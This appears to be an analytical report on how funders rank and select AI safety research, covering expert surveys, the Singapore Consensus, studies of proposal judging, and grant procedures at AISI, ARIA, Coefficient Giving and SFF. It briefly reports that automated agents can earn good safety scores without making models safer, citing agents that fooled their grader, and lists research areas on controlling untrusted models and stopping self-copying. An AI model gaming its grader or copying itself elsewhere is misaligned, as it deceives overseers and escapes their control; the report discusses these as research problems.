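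| 7 | Testing groups of agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of groups of agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| 45 | Safety by design | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| 76 | Mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it 5. If one had given it 4, its average importance rating would have been 4.67 and its score 19.83, and it would have ranked third.

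Nine ratings are too few to establish an area's rank. The published variances for monitoring AI agents imply a margin of error of almost three points each way, so its score could plausibly be from about 17 to 22.5. Every area in the top fifteen scores within that range, and monitoring AI agents was one of the five areas on which the raters agreed most. A funder can treat the top fifteen as a group worth looking at, but should ignore the order within it.

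The gap between the top and the bottom is more informative, though less than it seems. Four areas of basic theory about how neural networks learn all finished in the bottom nine, but this is weak evidence against theory because each had only three ratings. Respondents chose a broad heading and then rated the areas under it, so the same three people probably rated all four.

This design also meant that different people rated different areas. Those who rated agent monitoring, for example, had chosen agents as a subject they knew, and many probably worked on it. A high score may therefore reflect an area's promise or its researchers' enthusiasm. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't separate the two because the survey was anonymous, and they suggest that a future version ask respondents about their own fields.

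They also didn't apply their own rule consistently. The top fifteen was supposed to include only areas that averaged at least 4 for both statements, but the safety of interactions between agents (3.86) and how language models reason (3.50) fell short on tractability. The areas ranked 16th and 19th met the rule and should have taken their places. One was transparency and communication protocols, and the other was designing AI to accommodate several sets of values.

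Multiplying importance by tractability resembles the marginal-value formula, but these numbers measure agreement with a statement. Someone who thinks solving a problem would cut the risk by a fifth and someone who expects a cut of nine tenths could both tick "strongly agree". An area that everybody thought useless would still get 1 for importance, so it could score as much as 5. Respondents also weren't asked how much others already spend, though those who knew might have allowed for it when they imagined an extra $10 million.

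### What $10 million can't buy

Nine areas scored at least 4 for importance but noticeably lower for tractability.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Secure hardware and software supply chains | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| How language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Stopping a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 4.50 | 3.25 |
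| Running models in isolated, tamper-proof computing environments | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting altered models and poisoned training data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Training stronger models with the help of weaker ones, in steps | 4.00 | 3.22 |

Six of the nine concern security. A low tractability score means only that the raters doubted $10 million over two years would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for AI-specific security, and they think governments are well placed to pay for them. A donor on the scale of Coefficient Giving could also ask the same question about $100 million, and the ranking might change a good deal.

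Such a donor should first find out what developers are spending. A company's model weights are among its most valuable property, so it has commercial reasons to protect them from theft. It has less reason to pay for methods of getting a model to reveal what it knows, unless customers ask for them.

The survey can't help rank research on policy, governance, or how people and institutions use AI. O'Brien and colleagues excluded these topics because they wanted to compare technical measures applied to the model or its immediate surroundings. Their definition of severe harm also favours disasters, so it might not count the damage from a chatbot that made a million people somewhat lonelier.

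Another 29 areas, including all those under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, dropped out because too few people rated them. Of the respondents who described their expertise, 84 per cent named machine learning or computer science and 7 per cent named public policy, so the survey probably didn't reach many people who could have rated these subjects. A funder has no grounds for treating the missing areas as low priorities. One missing area was testing whether AI can automate AI research, which has since become much more pressing.

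### The negotiated consensus

The main international attempt to agree on research priorities began in Singapore in April 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is its second edition, published in July 2026 after a two-day meeting in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and officials from several governments' AI safety institutes.

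The steering committee had 14 members. Ten came from universities and research institutes, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and four researchers based in China. The others were an official from the Singaporean agency that helped run the process, the heads of two nonprofit or advisory groups concerned with AI safety, and Chris Meserole, who leads the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers.

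The organisers started with a draft that drew on the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence chaired by Bengio and backed by 29 governments, and on other recent lists of research priorities. They sent the draft to the committee and all participants, then revised it over several rounds of written and face-to-face comments. Casper and Mindermann don't mention a vote. The contributors took part as individuals, so having someone from OpenAI among them doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

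The 2025 edition sorted research into three groups: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. The new edition adds societal resilience as a fourth, because growing accidents and misuse showed that prevention wasn't enough. This group includes ways to patch software faster, share incident reports and screen orders for synthetic DNA. It stretches the meaning of AI safety research. Screening DNA orders doesn't make any AI system safer, though it may stop someone from acting on an AI system's advice.

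Neither edition ranks its priorities. The 2026 text arranges them under seven policy areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical security
- child safety and image-based abuse
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify
- loss of control over AI systems

It gives some hints about urgency. For instance, Casper and Mindermann write that better tests of dangerous abilities may be critical within months. But a funder with $10 million would find good reasons to spend it under every heading and little help in deciding what not to fund.

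Negotiated lists tend to grow too long because participants lose nothing by adding a topic, but removing one may offend the colleague who works on it. The final text also doesn't show how strongly people feel, so a topic that everyone can tolerate looks the same as one that everyone thinks essential.

A consensus is more useful than a survey average for finding research that rivals might do together. Casper and Mindermann give the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on safety information and standards. If researchers from American and Chinese companies both accept a topic, a funder has some reason to hope that the companies will share results on it.

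Meserole's seat raises the question of whether developers kept unwelcome topics off the list. The British partnerships that set medical research priorities don't let commercial interests take part in the ranking. The published document shows little sign of a veto here. It calls for research on models that reinforce users' harmful beliefs, a subject on which companies had published very little, and on secure ways to give outside auditors deeper access to models. It also notes that some companies revised their safety frameworks after their models crossed earlier risk thresholds. But this doesn't rule out a veto, because the document wouldn't show a topic that someone had persuaded the drafters to drop early on.

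### Where the survey and the consensus differ

Both methods give priority to tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring of AI agents and research on how agents behave in groups. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because the Singapore drafters worked partly from earlier priority-setting exercises.

The survey and the Singapore text differ most sharply on removing dangerous knowledge from models. In the survey, techniques for making targeted changes to a model's behaviour, including unlearning, averaged 3.00 for both statements and ranked 67th out of 76. Limiting a model's harmful abilities during its initial training ranked 62nd. The Singapore text recommends both kinds of work under several headings. Its contributors want methods that remove weapons knowledge or the ability to make fake nude images so thoroughly that nobody can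 easily train it back in.

Open-weight models are probably part of the explanation. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer monitor how they use it or withdraw it, so removing an ability before release is one of the few safeguards left. The survey covered these techniques in general, and only four or five people rated each one.

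The low scores may still be accurate on tractability. A problem can become more urgent without becoming easier to solve, and the Singapore participants didn't have to estimate what an extra $10 million would achieve. Before spending heavily on unlearning, a funder would want to know whether any recent method withstands a determined attempt to reverse it.

Other differences arise because the two exercises covered different harms. Child safety and mental health have their own headings in the Singapore text. In the survey, research on them would have scored well only if the raters thought it could prevent 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.

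A funder could combine the methods by using a negotiated text as the shortlist and asking a larger panel to score every topic on it. Each member might divide an imaginary $100 million among the topics. The scores would be comparable because everyone would judge the same list, and members would have to take money from one topic to give more to another.

The funder should publish the spread of opinions along with the averages. Safety by design received an average importance rating of 3.92, which looks like mild approval, but the 12 raters disagreed about it more than about any other area. Some must have thought it vital and others nearly worthless. A funder who wants to support a varied set of areas might well back one with a few strong believers, and would miss this one by reading only the ranking.

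### How well can anyone judge a proposal?

Experts who rate a whole research area have little more than a general impression to go on. A single proposal should be easier to judge because it contains a plan. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research.

Baig and colleagues used an AI model to write 135 proposals, starting from the questions behind real projects offered to research fellows at Anthropic. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal. They first scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To test whether a judgement would hold up, Baig and colleagues compared it with the scores of the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion.

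Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, which was 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement improved only when a researcher reported strong confidence, rising from 59 to 68 per cent.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues therefore kept only judgements that a researcher had made with strong confidence after discussion, and only if the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that other researchers would pick the same winner 77 per cent of the time. A stricter check, limited to pairs in which someone else had scored both proposals, gave 83 per cent but covered only 50 of the pairs. Both figures describe the clearest cases, so a funder should expect much less agreement when experts are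 unsure or think two proposals are nearly equal.

Some of the disagreement would be easy to prevent. Recordings of the discussions showed that 17 per cent of disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal, 9 per cent because somebody didn't know about earlier work, and 6 per cent because the text confused both readers. More careful reading wouldn't resolve the 23 per cent in which the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations, or the 21 per cent in which they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.

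The timetable allowed the researchers about six minutes alone with each proposal and four minutes to discuss it, which is very little for a decision about several months of research. With more time, they might have agreed more often or less often.

The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time. The other models scored too close to chance for a test of this size to show any skill. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. This is probably because the models overrated proposals that answered the question closely, despite instructions not to focus on this. A funder who used such a model to sort replies to a call for proposals might favour applicants whose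 proposals most closely repeated the call.

A reader of *TASTE* pointed out that the people had discussed their answers and the models hadn't. One of the researchers agreed it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of people after a discussion. The results therefore don't show that a model judges worse than a person working alone.

Baig and colleagues note that two of the models near chance, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Skill at other kinds of work therefore doesn't seem to carry over much to this one. But the test is too small to rank models precisely, since each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way.

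Models also have trouble proposing promising projects, at least in the four research fields covered by *IdeaTaste* (2026). Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which *IdeaTaste* compared with papers that people in those fields published in 2026. The models often picked the same tasks as the human researchers but seldom the same concrete approaches. Similarity to published work is a doubtful measure of quality because it penalises good ideas that everyone else has missed, so experts also compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which. They rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chances of success, and gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared.

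### What AI researchers can do without good judgement

AI agents do far better when they can measure their own success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

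This is compatible with the poor scores on proposals. An agent that can measure a fault can try many ideas and keep those that reduce it, without first identifying the best one. A person choosing between two proposals has to predict the outcome, and for much safety research there is no agreed way to measure it even after the work is done.

One *TASTE* researcher makes the same distinction between research that is easy to verify and research that isn't. The researcher expects models to get much better at the first kind by default, because people will keep building tests for it and using them to improve models. Nobody yet knows how much of that skill will carry over to the second kind.

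If a fault already has a good test, a funder may achieve more by paying for computing than by paying another researcher to think of remedies. Even that money may add little, because developers own the strongest agents and have commercial reasons to use them on faults that customers notice. An outside funder could still pay to repeat the developers' work openly, or to test whether remedies that work on small models also work on large ones.

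Human researchers are harder to replace in deciding what to measure. A chatbot might slowly make its users dependent on it, for example. Before an agent can work on that problem, somebody has to define unhealthy dependence, find out how it shows up over months of conversation, and build a test that a model can't pass merely by sounding less friendly. People also have to check the agents' results, because agents can learn to get a good safety score without making a model safer, just as DeepMind's agents fooled their grader.

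This supports the survey's preference for evaluations better than the scores do, since a sound new test now gives automated researchers something to work on. It also makes the survey's tractability ratings out of date. Respondents in early 2025 were estimating what $10 million would buy when people did nearly all the research. The same sum may now go much further on problems with a clear measure of success, but it probably buys little more than before on a problem such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where researchers often cannot independently check whether the answer is complete.

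## Selecting the projects

A funder that has ranked the research areas still has to decide whom to fund. AISI runs an open competition, Coefficient Giving trusts its grantmakers' judgement, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides the decision among a dozen outside evaluators.

### An open competition

AISI opened the first round of the Alignment Project, its pooled fund, in July 2025. Universities, nonprofits and companies could apply, usually for £50,000 to £1 million. The fund also encouraged people who had never worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists five criteria:

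- Relevance: the proposal addresses a well-defined problem within the fund's aims.
- Feasibility: the plan is realistic for the time and budget.
- Innovation: the work is original and goes beyond small improvements on earlier research.
- Actionability: it will produce something that developers, regulators or other researchers can use.
- Delivery: the team has the skills and record to do the work, and the budget is reasonable.

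Selection has two stages. Applicants first send a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they will deliver and 200 on the budget, plus their five most relevant pieces of earlier work. AISI checks that applicants are eligible and scores the idea against the criteria.

Each shortlisted applicant then works for four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert who helps improve the proposal. A panel independent of the sponsors assesses the revised proposal. Each organisation that contributes to the fund may also score the proposals by its own criteria before the final decision.

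The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, after expert reviewers and a moderation board had assessed the full proposals. About one in eight applications reached the shortlist, and 59 per cent of those received a grant.

So AISI made most of its rejections based on the short form. The published timetable allowed one week for that stage, which meant handling more than 110 applications a day. The sponsors, the panel and the moderation board were involved only with the one eighth of applications that passed. If AISI overlooked an excellent project, it probably did so in that first week.

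The short form does save applicants a great deal of work. If it takes a day and a full proposal takes ten, applicants spend about 1,800 working days on the two stages. If everybody had written a full proposal, they would have spent 8,000 days, nearly all of them wasted.

A more serious weakness is that none of the five criteria measures how much harm the research would prevent. A proposal can be relevant to alignment without being important. The innovation criterion also counts against anyone who wants to repeat a developer's experiment or retest an old safeguard on new models, even though an outside funder has good reasons to pay for both. AISI could easily fix both problems by adding a criterion for importance and letting applicants choose to be judged on usefulness instead of innovation.

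The competition is fairly open. Applicants knew the criteria in advance, and AISI answered questions in a public document and published the winners. But the contributors' own criteria are less open, which is a particular concern when some of the contributors are AI companies.

The field is also small enough that a fund's advisers can have ties to its applicants. The UK AI Security Institute lists Yoshua Bengio among the expert advisers who guide the fund's research focus, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, won one of the 60 grants. There is no sign that Bengio helped choose the winners, which is a separate role from guiding the fund's focus. Funds could settle questions about such ties by publishing a list of who withdrew from which decisions.

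### A director who must give reasons

ARIA, the public agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme, gives one person much more power. Under the procedure that ARIA (2024) describes, a programme director builds a set of projects around a single goal. Applicants first submit a concept paper of up to three pages. The director and at least one outside reviewer read it and encourage or discourage a full proposal, but the applicant decides whether to submit one.

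The director and at least three other experts, two of them from outside ARIA, then read each full proposal and meet to discuss it. The experts score it, but no expert can pass or fail a proposal. The director weighs their views, proposes a complete portfolio and defends it at a formal meeting inside the agency. The chief executive gives final approval. A director with a conflict of interest over a proposal has no access to it, and another director takes over.

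ARIA looks for proposals that "spike", meaning they are outstanding in some respects and may be weak in others. An ordinary panel that averages its scores tends to prefer proposals nobody dislikes. That would be bad for safety by design, because raters in O'Brien and colleagues' survey disagreed more about it than about any other area. A director can back such a proposal over a reviewer's objection and choose a project because it supplies a piece the others lack.

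The drawback is that all the projects may share the director's mistakes. If the theory behind the programme is wrong, even excellent reviewers can't correct the problem, because ARIA asks them to assess the proposals, not the theory. The director's justification is also internal, so colleagues can hold the director to account, but rejected applicants can't read it or challenge it.

### The grantmaker's judgement

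Coefficient Giving usually looks for grants to make instead of waiting for applications. A grantmaker talks to researchers, decides what is missing, and may ask someone to start an organisation to supply it. The grantmaker can also change a plan before recommending it, for instance by asking for a bigger computing budget or a different first hire. By 2026, according to Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient had also cut steps that caused delay, especially for grants that clearly exceeded its standard for funding.

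That helps explain how Coefficient approved the initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians in 12 days. The Alignment Project planned to take eight to ten weeks from its deadline to a decision, mostly for grants of £1 million or less.

Coefficient's biggest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Geoffrey Irving's Resolution, is roughly four times the Alignment Project's total funding. Typical grants need one extra signature, but more people may have approved this one because it wasn't typical. Resolution can presumably attempt experiments that 60 small teams couldn't. But if Irving's approach is mistaken, much more money will be lost than if one small team's approach is.

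Investigating grants for longer is worthwhile if it saves more than the delay loses. Suppose a funder is about to approve $100 million in grants, and a fifth of the money would go to projects that achieve nothing. Three more months of investigation would catch half of those projects and save $10 million, but it would also delay the good projects by three months. If the research will be useful only in the next three years, the delay would lose a twelfth of the value of the remaining $80 million, or about $7 million, so the investigation is just worth it. If it would catch only a quarter of the bad projects, it would save $5 million, and the funder should approve the grants at once.

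With ten useful years instead of three, the same delay would cost only $2 million, and the slower procedure would be better in both cases. So Coefficient's speed makes sense largely because its leaders think transformative AI may be close. Someone who expects it in 20 years should want more people to sign off on each grant.

This calculation leaves some things out. Extra investigation takes grantmakers' time, which is so scarce that good proposals have been waiting in a queue. But some grants do harm rather than just fail, for example by speeding up dangerous capabilities, and a second reader may notice that. A funder can get some of the benefits of both speed and scrutiny by approving a first instalment quickly and investigating properly before the next one. The word "initial" in the Tsimerman grant suggests that Coefficient had something like this in mind.

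Critics worry more about dependence on a small group than about speed. By a rough estimate, only 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating AI safety grants full time in early 2026. They read many of the same papers and ask the same researchers for advice, so their errors probably aren't independent. They may never consider a researcher none of them has met.

Coefficient holds some open calls. One, Project Tailwind, invites founders of new AI safety organisations to request anything from $200,000 to more than $200 million. However, Manifund found that Coefficient's public database included neither the Resolution grant nor the Tsimerman grant, although Coefficient had announced both. Outsiders can see that Coefficient made these grants but have little information about why.

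Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objects to grantmaking as a profession. He argues in an interview with Chen, *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, that grantmaking doesn't benefit from specialisation, because full-time grantmakers lose contact with the work they are judging. He thinks Coefficient did better when its staff spent part of their time on research and published their thinking. Habryka now runs a rival funding system, so he isn't neutral, but his point about publishing is easy to check, and a funder could act on it without dismissing any grantmakers.

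### Evaluators with separate budgets

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, tries to avoid handing the decision to any one person or committee. Habryka helped develop its method, the S-Process (the S stands for "simulation"). According to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the funders choose four to twelve evaluators, called recommenders, for each round.

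Each evaluator gives every applicant they assess a marginal value function rather than a vote. The function represents how much good the next dollar would do at each level of the applicant's total funding, whoever supplied it. It usually falls as funding rises, because returns diminish.

In this invented round, two evaluators, Ana and Ben, consider three applicants: a group that tests models, one that works on theory, and one that studies fraud. The numbers give the value of each successive $100,000.

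| Evaluator | Applicant | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Testing | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana | Theory | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ana | Fraud | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | Testing | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | Theory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | Fraud | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Each evaluator has $300,000, and they take turns to give away $100,000:

1. Ana gives to testing, which she values at 10.
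2. Ben also gives to testing. He values its second $100,000 at 7, and fraud's first at 6.
3. Ana now prefers theory (7) to a third payment for testing (6).
4. Ben gives to fraud (6).
5. Ana goes back to testing (6).
6. Ben gives to fraud again (4).

Testing gets $300,000, fraud $200,000 and theory $100,000. Theory and fraud both get money, even though Ben thinks theory is worthless and Ana thinks fraud is. If Ana and Ben had averaged their numbers and funded the best six items, testing would have received $400,000, and theory and fraud $100,000 each.

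The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) says that its S-Process favours applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion. An evaluator who strongly disagrees with a grant can publicly mark it with an asterisk but can't block it. In the 2025 round, the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio was recommended for $667,000 despite two asterisks.

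In a real round, the funder draws up similar functions for the evaluators themselves, stating how valuable it would be to let each of them direct the next dollar, rather than giving them fixed, equal budgets. The software then simulates the outcome, so the funder sees which grants another $1 million would produce before deciding how much to give. Habryka considers this the main attraction for a donor, who doesn't have to trust a foundation with the money before knowing where it will go.

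Moving last also lets the funder watch for evaluators who misstate their preferences to get a result they like better. Suppose Ana guesses that Ben will support testing, so she pretends to have no interest in it and gives all her money to theory. Testing then gets $200,000 from Ben, theory gets $300,000 and fraud gets $100,000. Ana's lie raises the value of the outcome from 31 to 33 by her real values, but lowers it from 30 to 21 by Ben's. The algorithm can't detect this, but a funder who reads the evaluators' notes might wonder why someone who praised the testing group gave it nothing.

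### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had twelve evaluators in its 2026 main round: six on a main track, three on a track about freedom from concentrated power and three on a track about fairness. About 200 applications reached them. To be sure of consideration, an applicant first needed a "speculation grant" from one of about 40 people who can approve quick grants from their own budgets. SFF says that over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Most applications without a speculation grant never reached the evaluators, so this figure doesn't measure an applicant's chance of success.

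The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected the round to distribute $14–28 million. Manifund reports that SFF recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, of which Tallinn funded $34.10 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a new funder that year, $29.03 million. Moskovitz's arrival doesn't explain the whole difference, since Tallinn's share alone was more than the top of the range. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the fund's later results show that every main round since late 2022 has exceeded its estimate. Because the funders set the total at the end, nobody knows the budget while the evaluators are working, and applicants can't plan around it.

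| Source of the recommendation | Estimate for 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | $10–20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom track | $2–4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness track | $2–4M | $8.02M |
| Average of all evaluators' functions | none | $10.40M |

The three evaluators on the freedom track directed almost half the money, an average of more than $10 million each. So if a funder trusts a few evaluators more than the rest, the S-Process can give each of them about as much influence as a professional grantmaker has.

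Evaluators may support applicants of any kind, so the track's name is a poor guide to what the money was for. In the previous year, the freedom evaluators recommended $13.99 million, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Nearly all of the $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, came from the freedom track.

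In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of the 2026 evaluators wrote that the job took much longer than the 30 hours SFF had said it would. At one point the evaluators had an hour to rate their interest in 150 to 200 applications, or about 20 seconds each. The applications were so long that this evaluator read none in full, and colleagues often relied on AI summaries.

The marginal value functions were also easy to get wrong. An experienced colleague had set every applicant's marginal value to reach zero by $1.7 million, and changed some of the curves after the critic questioned them. An SFF representative replied that evaluators had to form an opinion on only 50 proposals, and that speculation grants had already paid out over $8 million in April and May. Despite these criticisms, the critic thought the round would achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money.

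The worst problem arose outside the algorithm. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the rounds, can refuse to process a grant that the evaluators want. In 2026 it asked a panel of nine organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposals whose risks were disputed. In its early messages, SFC said the panel could approve or veto grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) calls this a miscommunication, for which the chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility, and says the panel's opinions aren't binding.

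Even a purely advisory panel can have conflicts of interest. SFC chose the panel's members from organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding, and looked especially for those active in the same field as the proposed grants, so they may compete with the applicants for money. Five of the nine members are anonymous. SFC usually tells the evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative, but shows individual answers only to its staff and the funders. This lets members speak frankly, but it also means that applicants can't find out whether a competitor advised against funding them.

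Ashkie later admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that SFC had not gone ahead with some of the applications evaluators recommended. Habryka says that SFC also blocked speculation grants to advocacy groups, delaying money for about 25 organisations. He guesses the total was between $3 million and $10 million. Most of these groups probably weren't doing research, but a research group in the same position would have been no better protected.

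In October SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, three days after announcing the round. SFF said it had learned of public statements by him that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a speculation grant. A private donor is entitled to refuse on such grounds, but a researcher who has planned a year's work around a grant needs to know the conditions beforehand. A rule published in advance would have been easier to obey and to contest.

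### Comparing the procedures

| | Alignment Project | Coefficient Giving | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Planned: 8–10 weeks from deadline to decision | 12 days in one case | About five months in 2026; speculation grants are quicker |
| Openness | Anyone eligible can apply; criteria and winners are public | Finds most grants itself; some open calls | Open application; publishes how much each track recommended |
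| Expertise | Outside reviewers and a moderation board | A specialist who may know the applicant well | Twelve part-time evaluators with different views |
| Accountability | Part of a government department, which answers to Parliament | Answers to its donors | Answers to its funders, who see the result before they pay |

Each procedure is best at something the others do badly. An open competition finds people the grantmakers don't know, such as the economists among the Alignment Project's winners. A grantmaker can create an organisation that nobody has applied to start. Separate budgets protect an unpopular idea that has one strong supporter.

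A large funder could use all three and reasonably choose among them by the size of the grant. A $50,000 project can go ahead on one person's enthusiasm. A grant as large as Resolution's could affect a whole field, so it should have outside reviewers and a published justification, even if that takes an extra month.

### How far reviewers agree

More reviewers help only if they can tell good proposals from bad ones. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), giving 25 real cancer research applications to 43 reviewers. Two reviewers' scores were no closer when they rated the same application than when they rated different ones. If that were true of grant review in general, funders might as well choose at random.

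The lack of agreement among reviewers probably doesn't hold in general. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, 16 at the first attempt and nine after revision, so the reviewers were comparing only good proposals. Elena Erosheva, Patrícia Martinková and Carole Lee examined this problem in *When zero may not be zero* (2021), using scores for the full range of applications at two organisations. Reviewers agreed to some extent across the whole range, but agreement often fell to about zero when the analysis included only the best applications.

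Reviewers still agree little across a whole range of proposals. John Jerrim and Robert de Vries (2020) analysed 15,000 reviews of 4,000 proposals to Britain's Economic and Social Research Council and found a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They also found that a single negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from around 55 to around 25 per cent, even if the other reviews were good. This supports ARIA's rule that no reviewer can fail a proposal, because one negative review often reflects the reviewer as much as the work.

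Averaging several reviews reduces the noise. If r is the correlation between two single reviews, the average of k reviews should correlate with the average of k others by

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.2, two reviews on each side give 0.33, three give 0.43, four give 0.50 and twelve give 0.75. The formula assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent, so it is too optimistic for a small field where everybody knows everybody.

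American public funders are scaling back peer review. The National Science Foundation cut its minimum number of outside reviews from three to two in December 2025 and made panels optional, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. UCSF's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* reports that NIH panels are discussing only 30 to 35 per cent of applications in 2026, down from about half, to clear a backlog. Applications in the middle third can still be funded without discussion.

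Reviewers who agree can still be wrong. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) followed more than 130,000 grants from the National Institutes of Health and found that better review scores predicted more publications and citations. But when Ferric Fang and colleagues (2016) looked only at projects that had scored in the top fifth, the scores predicted productivity poorly. Citations are a doubtful measure of prevented harm, but these results match the research on agreement. Reviewers are much more useful for removing weak proposals than for ranking strong ones. Baig and colleagues' safety researchers, who agreed on the better of two proposals only 53 per cent of the time, seem to fit this pattern.

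### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't rank the strong proposals, a funder can use a partial lottery. Reviewers reject the weak applications and perhaps accept a few outstanding ones, and the funder draws lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this for over a decade with its Explorer Grants, which support unusual ideas. A panel checks only that each proposal is workable and could be transformative. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a statistical model to find proposals too close to the cut-off to separate, and can then draw lots among them.

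AISI could have done something similar with its 101 shortlisted proposals. It might have funded the 30 that reviewers liked best, rejected the 30 they liked least, and drawn 30 more at random from the other 41, giving each of those a 73 per cent chance. If the panel would have picked the better of two such proposals 53 per cent of the time, a random draw would do almost as well, at 50 per cent, without requiring a meeting.

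A lottery also gives no advantage to applicants with a famous name or a well-connected supervisor. Applicants seem to accept lotteries for some grants. When Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed people who had applied for Explorer Grants, 63 per cent supported random selection for that scheme and 25 per cent opposed it. Only 40 per cent supported it for other grants.

The best argument for a lottery may be that it lets a funder measure the effect of its grants. Winners of an ordinary competition should do better than losers even if the money makes no difference, because the reviewers chose them for their promise. Winners and losers of a lottery differ only by luck, so AISI could compare the two groups three years later to learn how much its grants had changed, which no AI safety funder can measure well at present. With only 41 proposals the comparison would be rough, but combining several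 rounds could make it informative.

A lottery doesn't correct for a prejudice that reviewers share against a line of research, because they will reject those proposals before the draw. It is also a poor way to choose one $160 million organisation, since there may be no second candidate. And it favours applicants who submit many proposals. An applicant with a good AI model can now produce dozens of plausible ones in an afternoon, so a funder would have to limit each team to one entry and keep the first check strict. There is so far little evidence on whether research chosen by partial lottery turns out better or worse than research chosen by a panel.

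### Checks after the award

A funder that can't predict well which projects will succeed should at least check their results afterwards. The Alignment Project pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, although it may pay in advance in exceptional cases. Grantees also submit a final report, and the Alignment Project's team checks whether they achieved the agreed outcomes.

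Payment in arrears protects public money, but it suits a university better than a new nonprofit, which may have no savings to pay salaries with. Milestones can also penalize researchers for discovering that their method won't work. A team that finds this out in month two should say so and try something else, but it would then miss any milestone tied to the original method. A funder can avoid this problem by making the first milestone a test of the riskiest assumption and agreeing in advance that a clear negative result counts as meeting it.

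The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives most of its grants as general support, so recipients can change their plans without asking. Its main check is on the people who give out speculation grants. When one of their grants is settled in a later round, SFF credits the money back to their budgets. This gives them a reason to choose applicants that other evaluators will respect, who may not be the ones whose projects work.

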